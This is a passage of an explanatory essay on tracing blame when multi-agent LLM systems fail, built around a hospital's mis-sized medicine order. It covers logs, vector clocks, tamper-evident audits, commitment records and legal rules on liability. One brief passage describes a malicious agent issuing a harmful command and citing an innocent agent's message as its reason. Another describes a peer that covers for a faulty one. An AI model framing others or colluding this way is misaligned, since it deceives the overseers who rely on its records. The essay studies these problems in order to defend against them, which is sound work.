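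A rerun is often enough to repair a system. It is less useful to a lawyer who needs to know why the orchestrator skipped the check on a particular day, because it shows what the orchestrator tends to do, not why it did so that time. The defender's reply also weakens the original claim. Middleware records an agent's calls to its model whether or not another agent is in charge, so the better record does not depend on having an orchestrator.

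## The case that peer-to-peer systems can be made equally traceable

An orchestrator may not be necessary for a good record if middleware can log every agent's calls to its model without one. Supporters of peer-to-peer systems argue more broadly that investigators can trace a failure when the right records exist, and that a central agent is only one way to produce them.

The hospital's decision log recorded the order of events and who was supposed to do what, but one agent wrote it and could get it wrong. Peers need another source for this information, though they may be able to avoid depending on a single author.

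### Ordering events without a shared clock

The clocks of separate computers disagree slightly, so timestamps can place a reply before the question it answers. *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System* (Lamport, 1978) defines an order that does not need clocks. Event a happened before event b, written a → b, if a comes earlier in the same process, if a is the sending of a message and b is its receipt, or if a series of such steps leads from a to b. If neither event happened before the other, they are concurrent, and neither can have influenced the other through the recorded messages.

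Agents can track this relation with a vector clock, a list with one counter for each agent. Under the rules in *The Computer System Trail* (2026), an agent adds 1 to its own counter at every event and attaches the whole list to each message it sends. When it receives a message, it also raises any of its other counters that are lower than those in the message to match them. One event happened before another if at least one counter in its list is lower than the matching counter in the other event's list and none is higher.

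Suppose one of the three hospital reviewers, A, accepts the order for 600 doses and sends its acceptance to the other two, B and C. Each reads it and replies with its own acceptance. A places the order once it has both replies.

| Event | Clock (A, B, C) |
|---|---|
| A sends its acceptance | (1, 0, 0) |
| B receives A's acceptance | (1, 1, 0) |
| C receives A's acceptance | (1, 0, 1) |
| B sends its acceptance | (1, 2, 0) |
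| C sends its acceptance | (1, 0, 2) |
| A receives B's acceptance | (2, 2, 0) |
| A receives C's acceptance | (3, 2, 2) |
| A places the order | (4, 2, 2) |

B's acceptance has the higher second counter and C's has the higher third counter, so they are concurrent. Even if the timestamps put C's acceptance five minutes after B's, C was not responding to B's acceptance. If C had received B's message before accepting, the clock on C's acceptance would have been (1, 2, 3), and B's would have counted as earlier.

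Lamport's own clock gives each event a single number, which cannot show that two events are concurrent, as *Distributed Computing From First Principles* (2025) explains. If C had run one database query before accepting, its acceptance would have been number 4 and B's number 3, even though C had not seen B's acceptance.

Happened-before covers only potential causality, as *What Distributed Computing Got Wrong* (2026) calls it. A's acceptance came before the other two and could have influenced them. It did not, because each reviewer would have accepted anyway, but the clocks cannot show that.

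*Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* (Bollig, 2026) applies vector clocks to language-model agents. In its example, one agent tests a code change and another decides whether to merge it. The tester reports a pass, then finds a failure and reports that too, but the other agent merges the change before the second report arrives. A log sorted by sending time puts the failure report before the merge, which makes the merging agent look negligent. The vector clock shows that the agent had not received that report when it merged the change. An orchestrator assigns the work in this example, so having one does not prevent the problem.

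Bollig's method also lets a programmer make an action depend on what an agent has received. The merge goes ahead only if the latest test result the agent received is a pass for the same version of the code. The hospital could similarly block any acceptance until the reviewer has received a dated stock figure.

### Logs that a peer cannot quietly rewrite

Vector clocks are reliable only if agents report them honestly. In *PeerReview*, Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel (2007) dealt with dishonest reporting in networks of computers whose owners may not trust each other. They tested their system on a network file system, a peer-to-peer email service and a system for distributing data to many recipients.

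Each computer, or node, keeps its own log. Entry k has a sequence number s_k, a type t_k and content c_k, and the node calculates

h_k = H(h_{k−1} || s_k || t_k || H(c_k)).

H is a hash function, which turns any data into a short fingerprint, and || joins pieces of data. Each fingerprint depends on the previous one, so changing an old entry changes all later fingerprints.

A node could still change an entry and recalculate everything after it. *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* (2025), which uses this kind of chain for exchanges among language models, notes that the chain reveals tampering only to someone with a trusted copy of the latest fingerprint. PeerReview distributes such copies to the other nodes. A sender attaches a signed statement of its current sequence number and fingerprint to every message, and the recipient logs the message and returns a signed acknowledgement.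 Suppose reviewer B later claims that it accepted the order "subject to a shelf count". C has B's signed statement, and B cannot produce a log that contains the new wording and still matches that statement.

B might instead keep two logs, one to show A and one to show C. To prevent this, PeerReview assigns each node several witnesses, which are other nodes that collect its signed statements from everyone it deals with. The witnesses then ask the node for all the log entries those statements cover, which it cannot supply as a single chain if it has kept two conflicting logs. The witnesses also audit the node's behaviour by running a clean copy of its program on the logged inputs and comparing the outputs. Any other node can check a discrepancy for itself.

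Haeberlen and colleagues call a node faulty if it departs from its protocol, and detectably faulty if the departure affects a correct node through some series of messages. Their system guarantees that, eventually:

- every correct node permanently suspects a node that never acknowledges a correct node's message;
- if a node is detectably faulty because of some message, every correct node exposes or permanently suspects at least one faulty accomplice, meaning a node that sent messages which that message caused;
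- no correct node exposes another correct node or suspects one forever.

The guarantee about accomplices does not ensure that the original offender is exposed. If C breaks a rule in a message that only B receives, and B covers for C, the other nodes may be able to prove misconduct only by B.

The guarantees also require that nobody can forge signatures, that messages eventually arrive, and that each group made up of a node and its witnesses includes at least one correct node. The number of messages grows with the square of the number of nodes, which limits the full version to a few hundred nodes. Accepting a small chance of missing a fault makes much larger networks practical.

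In the hospital case, PeerReview would expose none of the three reviewers. It cannot check whether information from outside the system is true. Haeberlen and colleagues give the example of a weather station that reports a light breeze as a gale, and an outdated stock record causes the same problem. The reviewers also broke no rule by accepting the order without checking the figure, and PeerReview detects only violations of a protocol's explicit rules. If the protocol had required a dated shelf count before acceptance, all three reviewers would have been at fault, and PeerReview could have proved it from their logs.

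### Why replay is difficult with language models

PeerReview's audit assumes that a program given the same inputs always produces the same outputs. A language model's choices can vary by chance, so a reviewer that accepted the order in the original run might query it in the replay. The witnesses would then expose the reviewer even if it had followed every rule, which would break PeerReview's guarantee against false accusations.

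Recording the random choices does not always make an exact replay possible. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) describes an audit system for language-model agents and robots that can replay a run exactly only if the model weights are fixed, the environments are seeded, and replays run one at a time on an otherwise idle server. Processing several requests together changes the order of the arithmetic, and the resulting rounding differences can change the output. For models hosted by another company, Du and Chen repeat the step many times and report a statistical estimate. A witness might then find that B accepts undated figures in nine replays out of ten, which does not prove that its logged acceptance was a fault.

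Another option is to check the recorded actions without rerunning the model. Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026), in *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*, wrote rules as code, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside an approved list, and applied them to logs of agents' tool calls. The same log always produces the same verdict. Across three benchmarks, the system found a violation in 63.6 per cent of the runs that contained one, and in 79.8 per cent when the agents' software recorded approvals and security-relevant actions in a structured form. The false positive rate was about 7 per cent in both cases. Many of the missed violations depended on information that appeared only in ordinary conversation. Peers negotiate largely through conversation, so they need structured records at least as much as an orchestrator's workers do.

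Audita also requires every signed message to cite the messages its author acted on. Du and Chen treat a citation as an admission of cause, which is more specific than the happened-before relation because an agent may receive ten messages and act on only two. But a citation is the agent's own account, with the weaknesses of any reason a language model gives, and the record still omits influence outside the recorded channel.

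Malicious agents can also abuse citations. One could wait for an innocent agent's message, issue a harmful command and cite that message as the reason. If the malicious agent would have behaved well without the message, then the message is a but-for cause of the harm. Du and Chen therefore find an agent culpable only if it also breached a duty registered in advance.

Messages in Audita go to a designated recorder, which stores them but does not direct the agents, so a system can have a central record without central control. *HANSARD* (2026), a reference architecture for investigating agent systems, places recorders outside the agents to capture model calls, tool calls, messages, memory writes and delegations. It numbers the entries for each channel in sequence, so a missing entry leaves a gap in the numbering.

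Simulations provide some evidence that a shared record can support attribution without a central controller. *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (Alqithami, 2025) combined a tamper-evident ledger with statistical estimates of which agents influenced which events. When 10 per cent of the agents were adversarial, the method's top-ranked suspect was correct 97 per cent of the time on average. However, these were reinforcement-learning agents in two simulated tasks, not language models negotiating in ordinary language.

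### Recording who owes what to whom

Even a perfect log of messages may not show whose job it was to check the stock figure. An orchestrator's assignments do show this. *A Responsibility-Centered Coordination Mechanism for Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, 2026) offers a substitute for those assignments in peer-to-peer systems. Under its mechanism, RCM, an agent that delegates work stays responsible for managing it until the commitment ends. If the second agent delegates part of the work to a third, it still owes the first agent the result.

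Each delegation creates a record of the two parties, the outcome requested, the terms (including a test for completion), the current status and what each party must do at that stage. The delegator proposes the task, and the other agent can accept, decline or negotiate. Once it accepts, it must do the work, report important changes and submit evidence of the result. The delegator must monitor progress, step in if something goes wrong and check the evidence against the agreed test before marking the commitment as discharged. A commitment can also end as violated, cancelled, released or expired. Software blocks actions that don't fit the status, such as starting a task before anyone has agreed to it.

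Suppose reviewer A had delegated the stock check to B and required a dated figure for completion. If B submitted 400 without a date and A marked the task as complete, the record would show that B's result was defective and that A was wrong to accept it. The orchestrator's log showed the same two omissions, and neither record would show where the date was lost.

Nguyen and colleagues tested RCM with teams of sixteen agents running on either GPT-5.4 or Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model. They compared it with ten other methods: four decentralised ones (MAS-Broadcast, MachineSoM, Sparse MAD and AgentNet), three with roles or workflows designed by hand (MetaGPT, AutoGen and AgentVerse), and three that optimise the workflow automatically (AFlow, GPTSwarm and AgentPrune). The tests covered competition mathematics, programming and two sets of practical tasks, Claw-Eval and Claw-Eval-Live. For the practical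 tasks, the researchers divided the tools among the agents so that no agent could finish a task alone.

RCM scored 63.0 on Claw-Eval with Qwen3-4B, compared with 44.3 for the next best method, AgentVerse. This 18.7-point lead was its largest gain in task performance. With GPT-5.4, RCM led on Claw-Eval by 6.3 points. On Claw-Eval-Live, it led by 1.9 points with Qwen3-4B and 7.5 with GPT-5.4.

The 10.2-point gain in "responsibility" comes from Claw-Eval with GPT-5.4. The score is the plain average of four percentages, based mainly on how agents responded when a tool or the environment returned an explicit failure:

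| Measure | What it counts | RCM | AgentVerse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communicate | Failures that an agent then reported | 100.0 | 95.8 |
| Monitor | Failures followed by a relevant change of action | 99.0 | 95.7 |
| Intervene | Changes of action that resolved or bypassed the failure | 67.0 | 40.6 |
| Fulfilment | Average task completion score | 65.4 | 58.4 |
| Responsibility | Average of the four | 82.8 | 72.6 |

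About 6.6 of the 10.2 points come from better interventions. The commitment record seems to matter, because removing the tracking of each commitment's status cut the responsibility score from 82.8 to 47.8. But the score measures how well agents handle failures during a run, not whether an investigator can later determine who was responsible. It would probably miss the hospital's error, because the database returned an old figure of 400 without reporting a failure.

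Nguyen and colleagues tested attribution separately by using RCM's monitoring method to diagnose failed runs in the existing Who&When benchmark. With GPT-5.4, the method's average F1 score (which combines precision and recall) was 34.96, compared with 25.13 for the best baseline, OpenAI's older o3 model. With Qwen3-4B it scored 24.28, so much of the advantage may come from GPT-5.4 rather than the method. The test also doesn't show whether commitment records make failures easier to trace, because the failed runs came from systems other than RCM.

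### Whether commitments rebuild a hierarchy

A delegator in RCM has less authority than an orchestrator, although a sceptic could say that RCM makes peers traceable by turning them into small orchestrators. Nguyen and colleagues call the role "local orchestration", but the delegator's authority covers one task, ends with the commitment and depends on terms that the other agent could have refused. An agent can also be the delegator in one commitment and do the work in another.

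In the practical tasks, Nguyen and colleagues classified only 3.3 per cent of the runs as hierarchical cascades and 9.9 per cent as stars around one delegator. The most common pattern, at 35.2 per cent, was a linear sequence of agents supporting each other's work. These figures are weaker evidence against the objection than they appear, because each link in a sequence may still join an agent that delegates to one that answers to it.

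The sceptic is right that traceability here depends on assignments and acceptances, as it does in a hierarchy, but that does not mean one agent has to make all of them. The more serious limitation is that RCM helps only when one agent delegates to another. The three hospital reviewers vote as equals and have no obligations to each other, so there is no commitment to record unless the designers give each of them a duty to check.

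### Whose concession produced the outcome

A complete record may also fail to explain a negotiated result. Suppose B had asked for a shelf count, C had replied that the order must go out today, A had offered to mark it urgent, and B had then withdrawn the request. Signed logs and vector clocks can show every message and what each reviewer had received before sending it, but not whether C's pressure or A's offer changed B's answer, or whether A and C would have outvoted B anyway.

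An engineer can rerun B's last step without C's message and see how often B still concedes. Du and Chen use this kind of test before they report a cause. It works best for a single step, because if the engineer removes C's message from the middle of a long negotiation, the other agents may also respond differently, and the replay soon diverges from the original conversation. It would also help if B had cited the message that persuaded it, but only to the extent that the citation was accurate.

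An orchestrated system also has this difficulty. If an orchestrator reads conflicting advice from three workers and orders 600 doses, its log may not show which advice was decisive. The log does show which agent made the final choice, but a group of peers can record this too by requiring one of them to sign the final order. Neither arrangement is enough to assign responsibility when no single mistake was decisive.

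### When no company holds all the logs

Suppose reviewer A belongs to the hospital, B to the medicine's distributor and C to a purchasing firm. Reid and colleagues distinguish singular governance, where one organisation controls every agent, from federated governance, where several organisations share an environment under agreed rules. They warn that in a federated system each organisation loses unilateral control of the whole system. An open environment may not even have common rules. Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, in *Practical accountability for distributed systems*, add that the administrators can each observe only their own computers and may be competitors reluctant to share information.

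Signed messages and acknowledgements still help, because they give each company evidence about the others. The hospital can prove what B sent and what B acknowledged receiving. As with any outside supplier's agent, the hospital cannot see B's internal steps unless the distributor hands over its log. PeerReview's audits also need a working copy of each node's program, which for B could mean its model, prompts and tools. A distributor might well refuse to give these to a customer.

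Companies can commit to their records without revealing them. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) proposes storing fingerprints of agents' messages and human approvals outside the system that produced them. If the distributor later discloses its log, the fingerprints show whether the entries existed at the time and whether anyone has changed them since, but not whether they were true. *Policy-Controlled Offline-Verifiable Accountability for Cross-Organization Agent Messaging* (2026) proposes bundles of preserved evidence that another party can check offline.

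The distributor could also show different versions of its log to the hospital and the purchasing firm. In *NovaFabric* (2026), independent witnesses sign each checkpoint of a log before others accept it, which makes it harder to maintain two versions. This depends on the witnesses doing their work, and they may have little reason to. *FullReview* (Diarra, Ben Mokhtar and colleagues, 2014) presents an alternative to PeerReview designed for networks with selfish nodes. The hospital would be safer acting as one of B's witnesses itself, or paying an outside firm to do it.

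Witnesses also need to know whose signature they are checking. *PANDA* (Laws and Nita-Rotaru, 2026) describes a network without a central authority, in which existing members certify a new agent's key after confirming its identity by some other means. Each agent chooses how long a chain of certificates it will trust. These certificates can establish that B signed the acceptance, but principal attribution also requires a record linking B to the distributor.

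Hua and colleagues address the problem of a company withholding its log. The company running an agent keeps the full log, but its software sends the user a signed fingerprint after every entry. If the user makes a claim, the company has three days to give the log to an independent verifier. If the log is missing or doesn't match the fingerprints, the user wins and is paid from money the company deposited in advance.

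The rule gives the company a reason to preserve evidence against itself. But it works only if the company has installed the recording software correctly, and it does not cover work that the agent passes to another agent without that software. The hospital cannot impose the rule after the shortage, so the companies would have to agree in advance which records to keep, who may inspect them and what happens if one goes missing, apart from the legal question of who pays. Without an agreement, the hospital could prove that the distributor's agent accepted the order but might never learn what stock information the agent had.

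## The case for naming a responsible person or company in advance

The approaches so far all depend on records, which can be incomplete, misleading or held by a company that won't share them. Patients who went without their medicine would have to wait while engineers and lawyers worked through those records. A fourth position is that someone should be answerable without that wait. Before the system runs, the hospital and its suppliers agree which person or company will explain any failure and bear the consequences, whichever agent caused it.

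*LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a review of 122 studies on accountability for language-model applications, observes that deployments routinely lack a named accountable actor. It also finds that writers on the subject call for human oversight without stating who reviews the output, on what evidence, and with what authority to overrule it.

### Four ways to decide who answers

Public administration has long faced this choice. In *Public Accountability*, Bovens (2005) describes accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court or a parliament. The actor explains its conduct, and the forum questions the explanation and passes judgement, sometimes with a penalty. Bovens distinguishes four strategies for deciding whom to call to account when many people contributed to a failure.

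| Strategy | Who answers | Attraction | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate | The organisation as a whole | The forum need not identify any individual | Penalties may come too late, hit innocent members or come out of public funds |
| Hierarchical | The person at the top | Everyone knows whom to call | Information reaches the top late or incomplete |
| Collective | Any member, on behalf of all | The forum can call any member | It ignores differences in what the members did |
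| Individual | Each person, according to their contribution | Blame matches conduct | Individuals may have had little freedom to act differently |

Thompson defends the individual strategy, which is the hardest to settle in advance because nobody yet knows who will contribute what. The corporate and hierarchical strategies don't have this difficulty. If the hospital has named itself or its purchasing director, the patients know on the first day whom to call.

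Naming the director does not have to end the search for the people who contributed, although Thompson complained that it often does. Bovens describes a chain of command in which the person at the top answers to outsiders and can then hold the next level down to account, and so on. The chain has to end with a person or an organisation. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* that no legal system treats AI systems as legal persons. An agent can therefore have tasks but no legal duties.

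Bovens thinks the collective strategy suits only special cases, such as small public bodies whose members decide as colleagues. The hospital's three peer reviewers resemble such a body, but only their owners could answer for them. If a different company owned each reviewer, the patients could hold any one of the three companies to account for the whole shortage. That would be convenient for the patients but possibly unfair to the company they chose. When everyone shares responsibility for a job, there is also a danger that no one will take it on, which *Research funders’ roles and perceived responsibilities* describes in healthcare organisations.

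### Responsibility for preventing the shortage

Ibo van de Poel, Lambèr Royakkers and Sjoerd Zwart distinguish responsibility for what has happened from responsibility for what ought to happen. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, their book *Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands* describes three backward-looking kinds of responsibility: accountability, blameworthiness and liability. The two forward-looking kinds are obligation, which means having to make sure something happens, and virtue, which means taking on such obligations voluntarily and with judgement.

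Giving one person an obligation in advance can avoid the problem of many hands, because others can then reasonably hold at least that person responsible for failing to meet it.

Suppose the hospital makes its chief pharmacist responsible for ensuring that no order relies on an undated stock figure. *The Food Warden*, a study of responsibility in synthetic biology, explains how such a responsibility could later justify blame. Blame usually requires wrongdoing, and failing to meet a forward-looking responsibility can count as wrongdoing. If the pharmacist never arranged for a date check, she did something wrong, even if nobody can tell which agent could have caught the error. If she arranged a sound check and the shortage had another cause, she may have to explain the shortage without being to blame for it.

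The same study separates a duty, which prescribes an action such as "check the date", from a responsibility, which prescribes an outcome such as "keep enough medicine in stock". A responsibility covers failures that nobody foresaw, which is useful with agents whose behaviour is hard to predict. It also makes the pharmacist answerable for events she may be unable to control.

One principle van de Poel and colleagues consider gives the obligation to whoever is best placed to bring about the result. The reviewer objects that this person may have something more valuable to do. The chief pharmacist may be the best at spotting a wrong stock figure but still be more useful checking prescriptions.

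The timing of the appointment matters too. Bovens cites a review by the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock, who found that people think most self-critically if they learn before forming an opinion that they will have to justify it to an audience. That audience should be well informed, care about accuracy and how people reach their decisions, and have views that those people don't know. An audience that cares only about results tends to make decisions worse. The hospital would therefore do better to question the pharmacist regularly about how she supervises the agents than to wait for a shortage and ask why it happened.

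Some philosophers doubt that anyone can properly fill such a role, because they think AI creates a "responsibility gap" in which nobody has enough control over the system to be morally responsible for a harm. Llorca Albareda (2025), in *Uncovering the gap*, argues that this gap reduces to one of two older problems, depending on what kind of agency one attributes to AI. It is either the problem of many hands or a problem of collective responsibility, in which we stop looking for responsible individuals and accept that a collective can itself be a responsible agent.

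In the hospital, the first possibility means working out what the purchasing staff, the suppliers and the keepers of the stock record each owed the patients. Under the second, the hospital itself can be responsible. If Llorca Albareda is right, it makes sense to look for remedies in existing institutions, which supports naming someone in advance. But reducing the gap to the problem of many hands does not solve that problem or show whom the hospital should name.

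### Tying each agent to an owner

Reid and colleagues suggest attaching operational accountability to roles that the organisation allocates in advance, such as the system's owner or the person with authority to approve its actions. Someone then answers for the outcome even if investigators never identify a decisive agent.

A list of roles is of little use if nobody can connect an agent's actions to it, which can happen when agents share credentials. If the hospital's pharmacy and purchasing department both run agents through one service account, the database records that the account sent a query but not whose agent sent it. Reid and colleagues recommend treating each agent as a separate actor in the organisation's ordinary identity and access management system, with its own specified permissions rather than an employee's login.

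If one stock agent answers queries from the pharmacy, the purchasing department and the wards, its separate identity doesn't show who wanted the figure of 400, so the hospital also has to record the principal for each task. In an orchestrated system, the orchestrator must pass that record on with the task, or the stock agent's log will show only that the query came from the orchestrator.

Reid and colleagues want each agent to have a named owner, who would also oversee its configuration and behaviour. They regard shared accounts, unrecorded principals and agents with no linked owner as gaps that organisations could close with mature technology.

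The owner and the principal may be different people. The hospital's IT manager could own the stock agent while the pharmacy asks it for a figure. The IT manager would be responsible if the agent dropped dates, and the pharmacy would be responsible if it asked the agent for a figure knowing it was unreliable. An organisation that records only one of them could hold the wrong one responsible.

### What California and the European Union require

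California's AB 316 removes one way for companies to avoid responsibility for harm caused by AI. The bill added section 1714.46 to the state's Civil Code, effective 1 January 2026. A defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly caused harm may no longer argue in defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

When the Office of Senate Floor Analyses wrote *AB 316* (2025), a briefing for legislators, it knew of no defendant who had succeeded with this argument. The briefing's example of an attempt comes from Canada, where Air Canada's chatbot told a passenger that he could buy a full-fare ticket and claim a bereavement discount afterwards. The airline refused the discount and argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and ordered the airline to pay $812.02.

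The California rule does not make anyone liable, so the patients would still have to prove their case. It explicitly lets defendants present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of "any other person or entity". Two business groups had feared that the bill would exclude such evidence, and the Senate amended it in September 2025 to clarify the point. The hospital could not defend itself by saying that its agents acted on their own, but it could argue that the stock agent's supplier had been careless, and it would need records to support that.

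The EU's AI Act requires any system it classes as high-risk to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime (Article 12). The system's provider (broadly, the company that develops it or markets it under its own name) and its deployer (the organisation using it) must keep the logs under their control, generally for at least six months (Articles 19 and 26). Article 26 comes closest to naming someone in advance, because it requires deployers to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

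None of these duties applies yet. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date covers systems used in listed areas such as employment and credit, and the later one covers AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices. A system that only orders stock for a hospital would probably fall outside both groups. The EU has also dropped a proposed directive on AI liability, as AIhub notes, so the AI Act's logs would not come with matching rules on compensation.

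### When several companies supply the agents

In a blog post on liability for multi-agent systems, Srinivasan argues that current law assumes a single AI system with an identifiable developer and a human who authorised it. But an orchestrator may choose other companies' agents while it is running, in which case no person selected the combination that caused the harm. She discusses three legal doctrines that a court might try to apply.

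The component-parts doctrine in American product liability generally protects a company that supplied a sound part for someone else's defective product. Srinivasan points out that the doctrine assumes the parts are fixed and chosen beforehand. If the hospital's orchestrator picked a stock agent from an online marketplace, a court would have to decide whether the orchestrator's developer had "assembled" a product from a part the developer didn't know existed.

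Vicarious liability makes one party answer for another's wrongdoing, as when an employer pays for an employee's carelessness. Employers can be liable even for careless acts they never authorised, if those acts fall within the employee's job. Srinivasan therefore overstates the requirement in saying that the employer must have authorised the specific action. Srinivasan also says that chains of agents across companies break the line of authority. A more basic obstacle is that a software agent is neither an employee nor a legal person, so it has committed no wrong for another party to answer for. A court would have to look for carelessness by the people and companies around it.

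Under joint liability, several wrongdoers can each be liable for the same harm. Srinivasan is concerned that without a record of each handoff, the patients may be unable to show which company's agent contributed, and the court has no basis for dividing the fault. If each contributor were liable for the full amount, the patients would not need the court to divide the fault, but they would still have to show that the company they sued had contributed. That company would then have to pursue the others for their shares.

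Srinivasan also says that AB 316 does not specify which of several companies loses the autonomy defence. The text of AB 316 suggests that they all do, since it covers any defendant who developed, modified or used AI that allegedly caused the harm. It does not specify how to divide liability among them.

Neither AB 316 nor the AI Act distinguishes an orchestrator's supplier from a peer's, but the AI Act may affect them differently in practice because of what each sells. A company that sells an orchestrator and its workers as one product under its own name would normally be the provider of the whole system, while a company that sells a single reviewer would normally be the provider of that reviewer at most. A company that sold all three reviewers as a package would be in the same position as the orchestrator's supplier.

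One option Srinivasan suggests is to presume that the orchestrating agent's developer bears primary responsibility unless it can show otherwise. This would give the patients a defendant straight away and put the burden of producing records on a company likely to have them. But it would not help the patients in the peer-to-peer version, and it could encourage companies to call their products peer-to-peer to avoid the presumption.

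Naming someone in advance is also harder when several companies are involved and none is in charge of the others. *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies* makes this point about automated cars, which often come from networks of developers with no clear hierarchy. Within one large organisation, it is fairly clear who should answer for whose work. In a network, the companies have to agree on who is responsible, and each has a reason to prefer that another be named.

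Srinivasan wants regulators to require a log of every handoff and an identity standard linking each agent to its developer. Reid and colleagues' identifiers link an agent to its owner in the organisation that runs it. The patients may need both links, because the developer knows how the agent works and the owner decided to rely on it.

### When the named person has little control

The main objection to naming someone in advance is that the person named may be the one least able to prevent the harm. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system can take the blame for its failure despite having had limited control. She calls such an operator a "moral crumple zone" because taking the blame protects the technology's reputation, as a car's crumple zone protects the driver in a crash.

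Suppose the hospital names a purchasing clerk, who has to approve several hundred orders from the agents each day. Reid and colleagues warn that reviewers in this position come to trust automated output too readily, and that repeated requests for approval make them less careful. The order for 600 doses looks like all the others, and the clerk, though officially in charge, approves it.

Senior people can be in a similar position. Bovens describes how Derek Lewis, the head of the British Prison Service, lost his job after IRA prisoners escaped, even though he had met almost all the targets in his contract. The case did not involve AI, but it shows how naming a responsible person in advance can also provide a scapegoat.

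Porter and colleagues offer a way to test an appointment before anything goes wrong. A role should be clearly stated, suited to its context, achievable with the person's abilities and support, and compatible with their other duties. They give the example of a human expected to take over an automated vehicle instantly, which is unrealistic. The clerk's role also fails the test if the clerk has only a few seconds for each order, or if the hospital rewards the clerk for clearing the queue.

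Supporters of naming someone in advance can reply that liability should fall on those with the power to change the system. The clerk can only refuse individual orders, while the purchasing director can slow the orders down, hire more reviewers or stop using the agents, and the orchestrator's supplier can make the date a required field. On this view, the hospital and the supplier should be liable for the shortage, and the clerk should answer only for careless work, and only if the job could have been done well.

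Reid and colleagues' proposals for oversight would give a reviewer more of that power. A reviewer should be able to stop an agent, withdraw its access to tools and roll back its actions. The organisation should set a maximum workload and slow the system down when requests exceed it. It should also add known errors to the queue to test whether reviewers catch them. A hospital that is unwilling to do this for the clerk should name someone who already has the authority.

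Naming a responsible party in advance works best when that party can change the whole system. Whoever controls an orchestrator's instructions can change what happens at every handoff. Among peers, whoever set the approval rule has some of the same power and could, for example, require a dated stock figure before any vote. But if three companies supply a hospital's reviewing agents, each can change only its own, and the hospital may be unable to change how any of them works internally. Dividing liability by each company's power to prevent the error then requires knowing what each could have done, which brings back some of the investigation that naming someone was supposed to avoid.

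A well-chosen owner still needs to know what to repair. The purchasing director could explain the shortage to the patients and compensate them within a week without knowing whether the stock agent dropped the date or the database never supplied it. In a system this small, she could fix both and add a check before every order. With fifty agents from a dozen suppliers, rebuilding everything after each failure would be impractical, and if she guessed wrong about what to repair, she would soon be responsible for another shortage.

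## Whether there is a single agent to blame

The purchasing director can repair the faulty agent only if there is one. Defenders of a central log assume that the log will identify it, and supporters of peer-to-peer systems assume that signed messages and commitments will. Critics of the log expect it to identify the wrong agent, but they also assume that a single agent is at fault. Naming someone in advance as responsible is the only approach that gives the patients an answer even if no single agent was at fault.

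### Three ways causal attribution fails

Reid and colleagues describe three ways causal attribution can fail. The record may be incomplete or fragmented. It may be complete but leave the decisive step hard to identify. Or there may be no decisive step, because the harm arose from the interaction of many individually reasonable actions. They call this last case diffuse causation.

An operator can fix an incomplete record. Chen and colleagues examined the 184 failures in Who&When, a benchmark whose logs contain agents' outputs but not their inputs. They found that developers could not reliably attribute at least 21 per cent of the failures. Line 4 of the hospital's log also omits the agent's input, which a full trace would include.

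A complete record can still be hard to interpret. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) had three experts label the failures in the Who&When dataset, which took each expert 23 to 31 hours. The experts were unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of their labels. Often several agents had made mistakes, and the experts had to decide which mistake was the most serious. If the record is already complete, investigators need better analysis, such as rerunning a step with one thing changed, although Reid and colleagues call the problem a matter of better record-keeping.

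Neither remedy helps with diffuse causation. Suppose ten hospitals' purchasing agents see the same warning of a shortage, and each orders 100 extra doses from a supplier with 600 to spare. Each order is sensible on its own, but together they exhaust the supply, and would do so even if any one agent ordered nothing. A longer log would add detail about the orders but would not identify a single agent at fault. Reid and colleagues conclude that investigators can attribute such a harm only to the participating agents collectively.

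The peer-to-peer version of the hospital order case is less clear. None of the three reviewers broke a rule, but accepting an undated stock figure was not obviously reasonable. Whether any single agent caused the shortage depends on the investigator's test for causation.

### Four tests on the same failure

The outdated record helped cause the shortage in both versions, but none of the agents wrote it, so the tests take it as given. They also take the peers' proposed order as given, and assume that someone would have corrected the order to 960 doses if the reviewers had blocked it.

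Under the but-for test, an agent is a cause of the shortage if the shortage would not have happened without that agent's mistake. In the orchestrated version, either agent could have prevented the shortage on its own, so both are but-for causes. In the peer-to-peer version, no single reviewer is a but-for cause, because if one had refused, the other two acceptances would still have sent the order. An investigator can apply the test to pairs of reviewers, since any two refusals would have blocked the order, but there are three such pairs and no reason to prefer one of them.

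**The decisive-error test** comes from Zhang and colleagues. Let Z(τ) be 1 if a run τ failed and 0 if it succeeded. The investigator replaces agent i's mistake at step t with a correct action, keeps the earlier steps, and adjusts the later ones. This gives a modified run τ^(i,t). The mistake is decisive if

Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ^(i,t)) = 0.

If several errors are decisive, the earliest counts as the principal cause. In the orchestrated version, both omissions are decisive, and the stock agent's is the principal cause because it came first. In the peer-to-peer version, no error is decisive, because correcting one acceptance leaves two others.

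The result for the peers depends on leaving the other acceptances as they were. Each reviewer would have accepted whatever the other two did, so a refusal by A would not have changed B's or C's decision. Zhang and colleagues, however, say that the later actions are "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". Taken literally, this could turn B's and C's acceptances into refusals once A had refused, which would make A's acceptance the decisive error.

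**The inevitability test**, from Chen and colleagues, looks for the earliest step after which every feasible continuation fails:

t* = min {t : every feasible continuation after step t ends in failure}.

In the orchestrated version, this test points to the orchestrator, which could still have checked the date after the stock agent left it out. The decisive-error test pointed to the stock agent from the same log. More logging would not settle the disagreement, because the decisive-error test identifies the earliest mistake that mattered, while this test identifies the last missed chance to recover.

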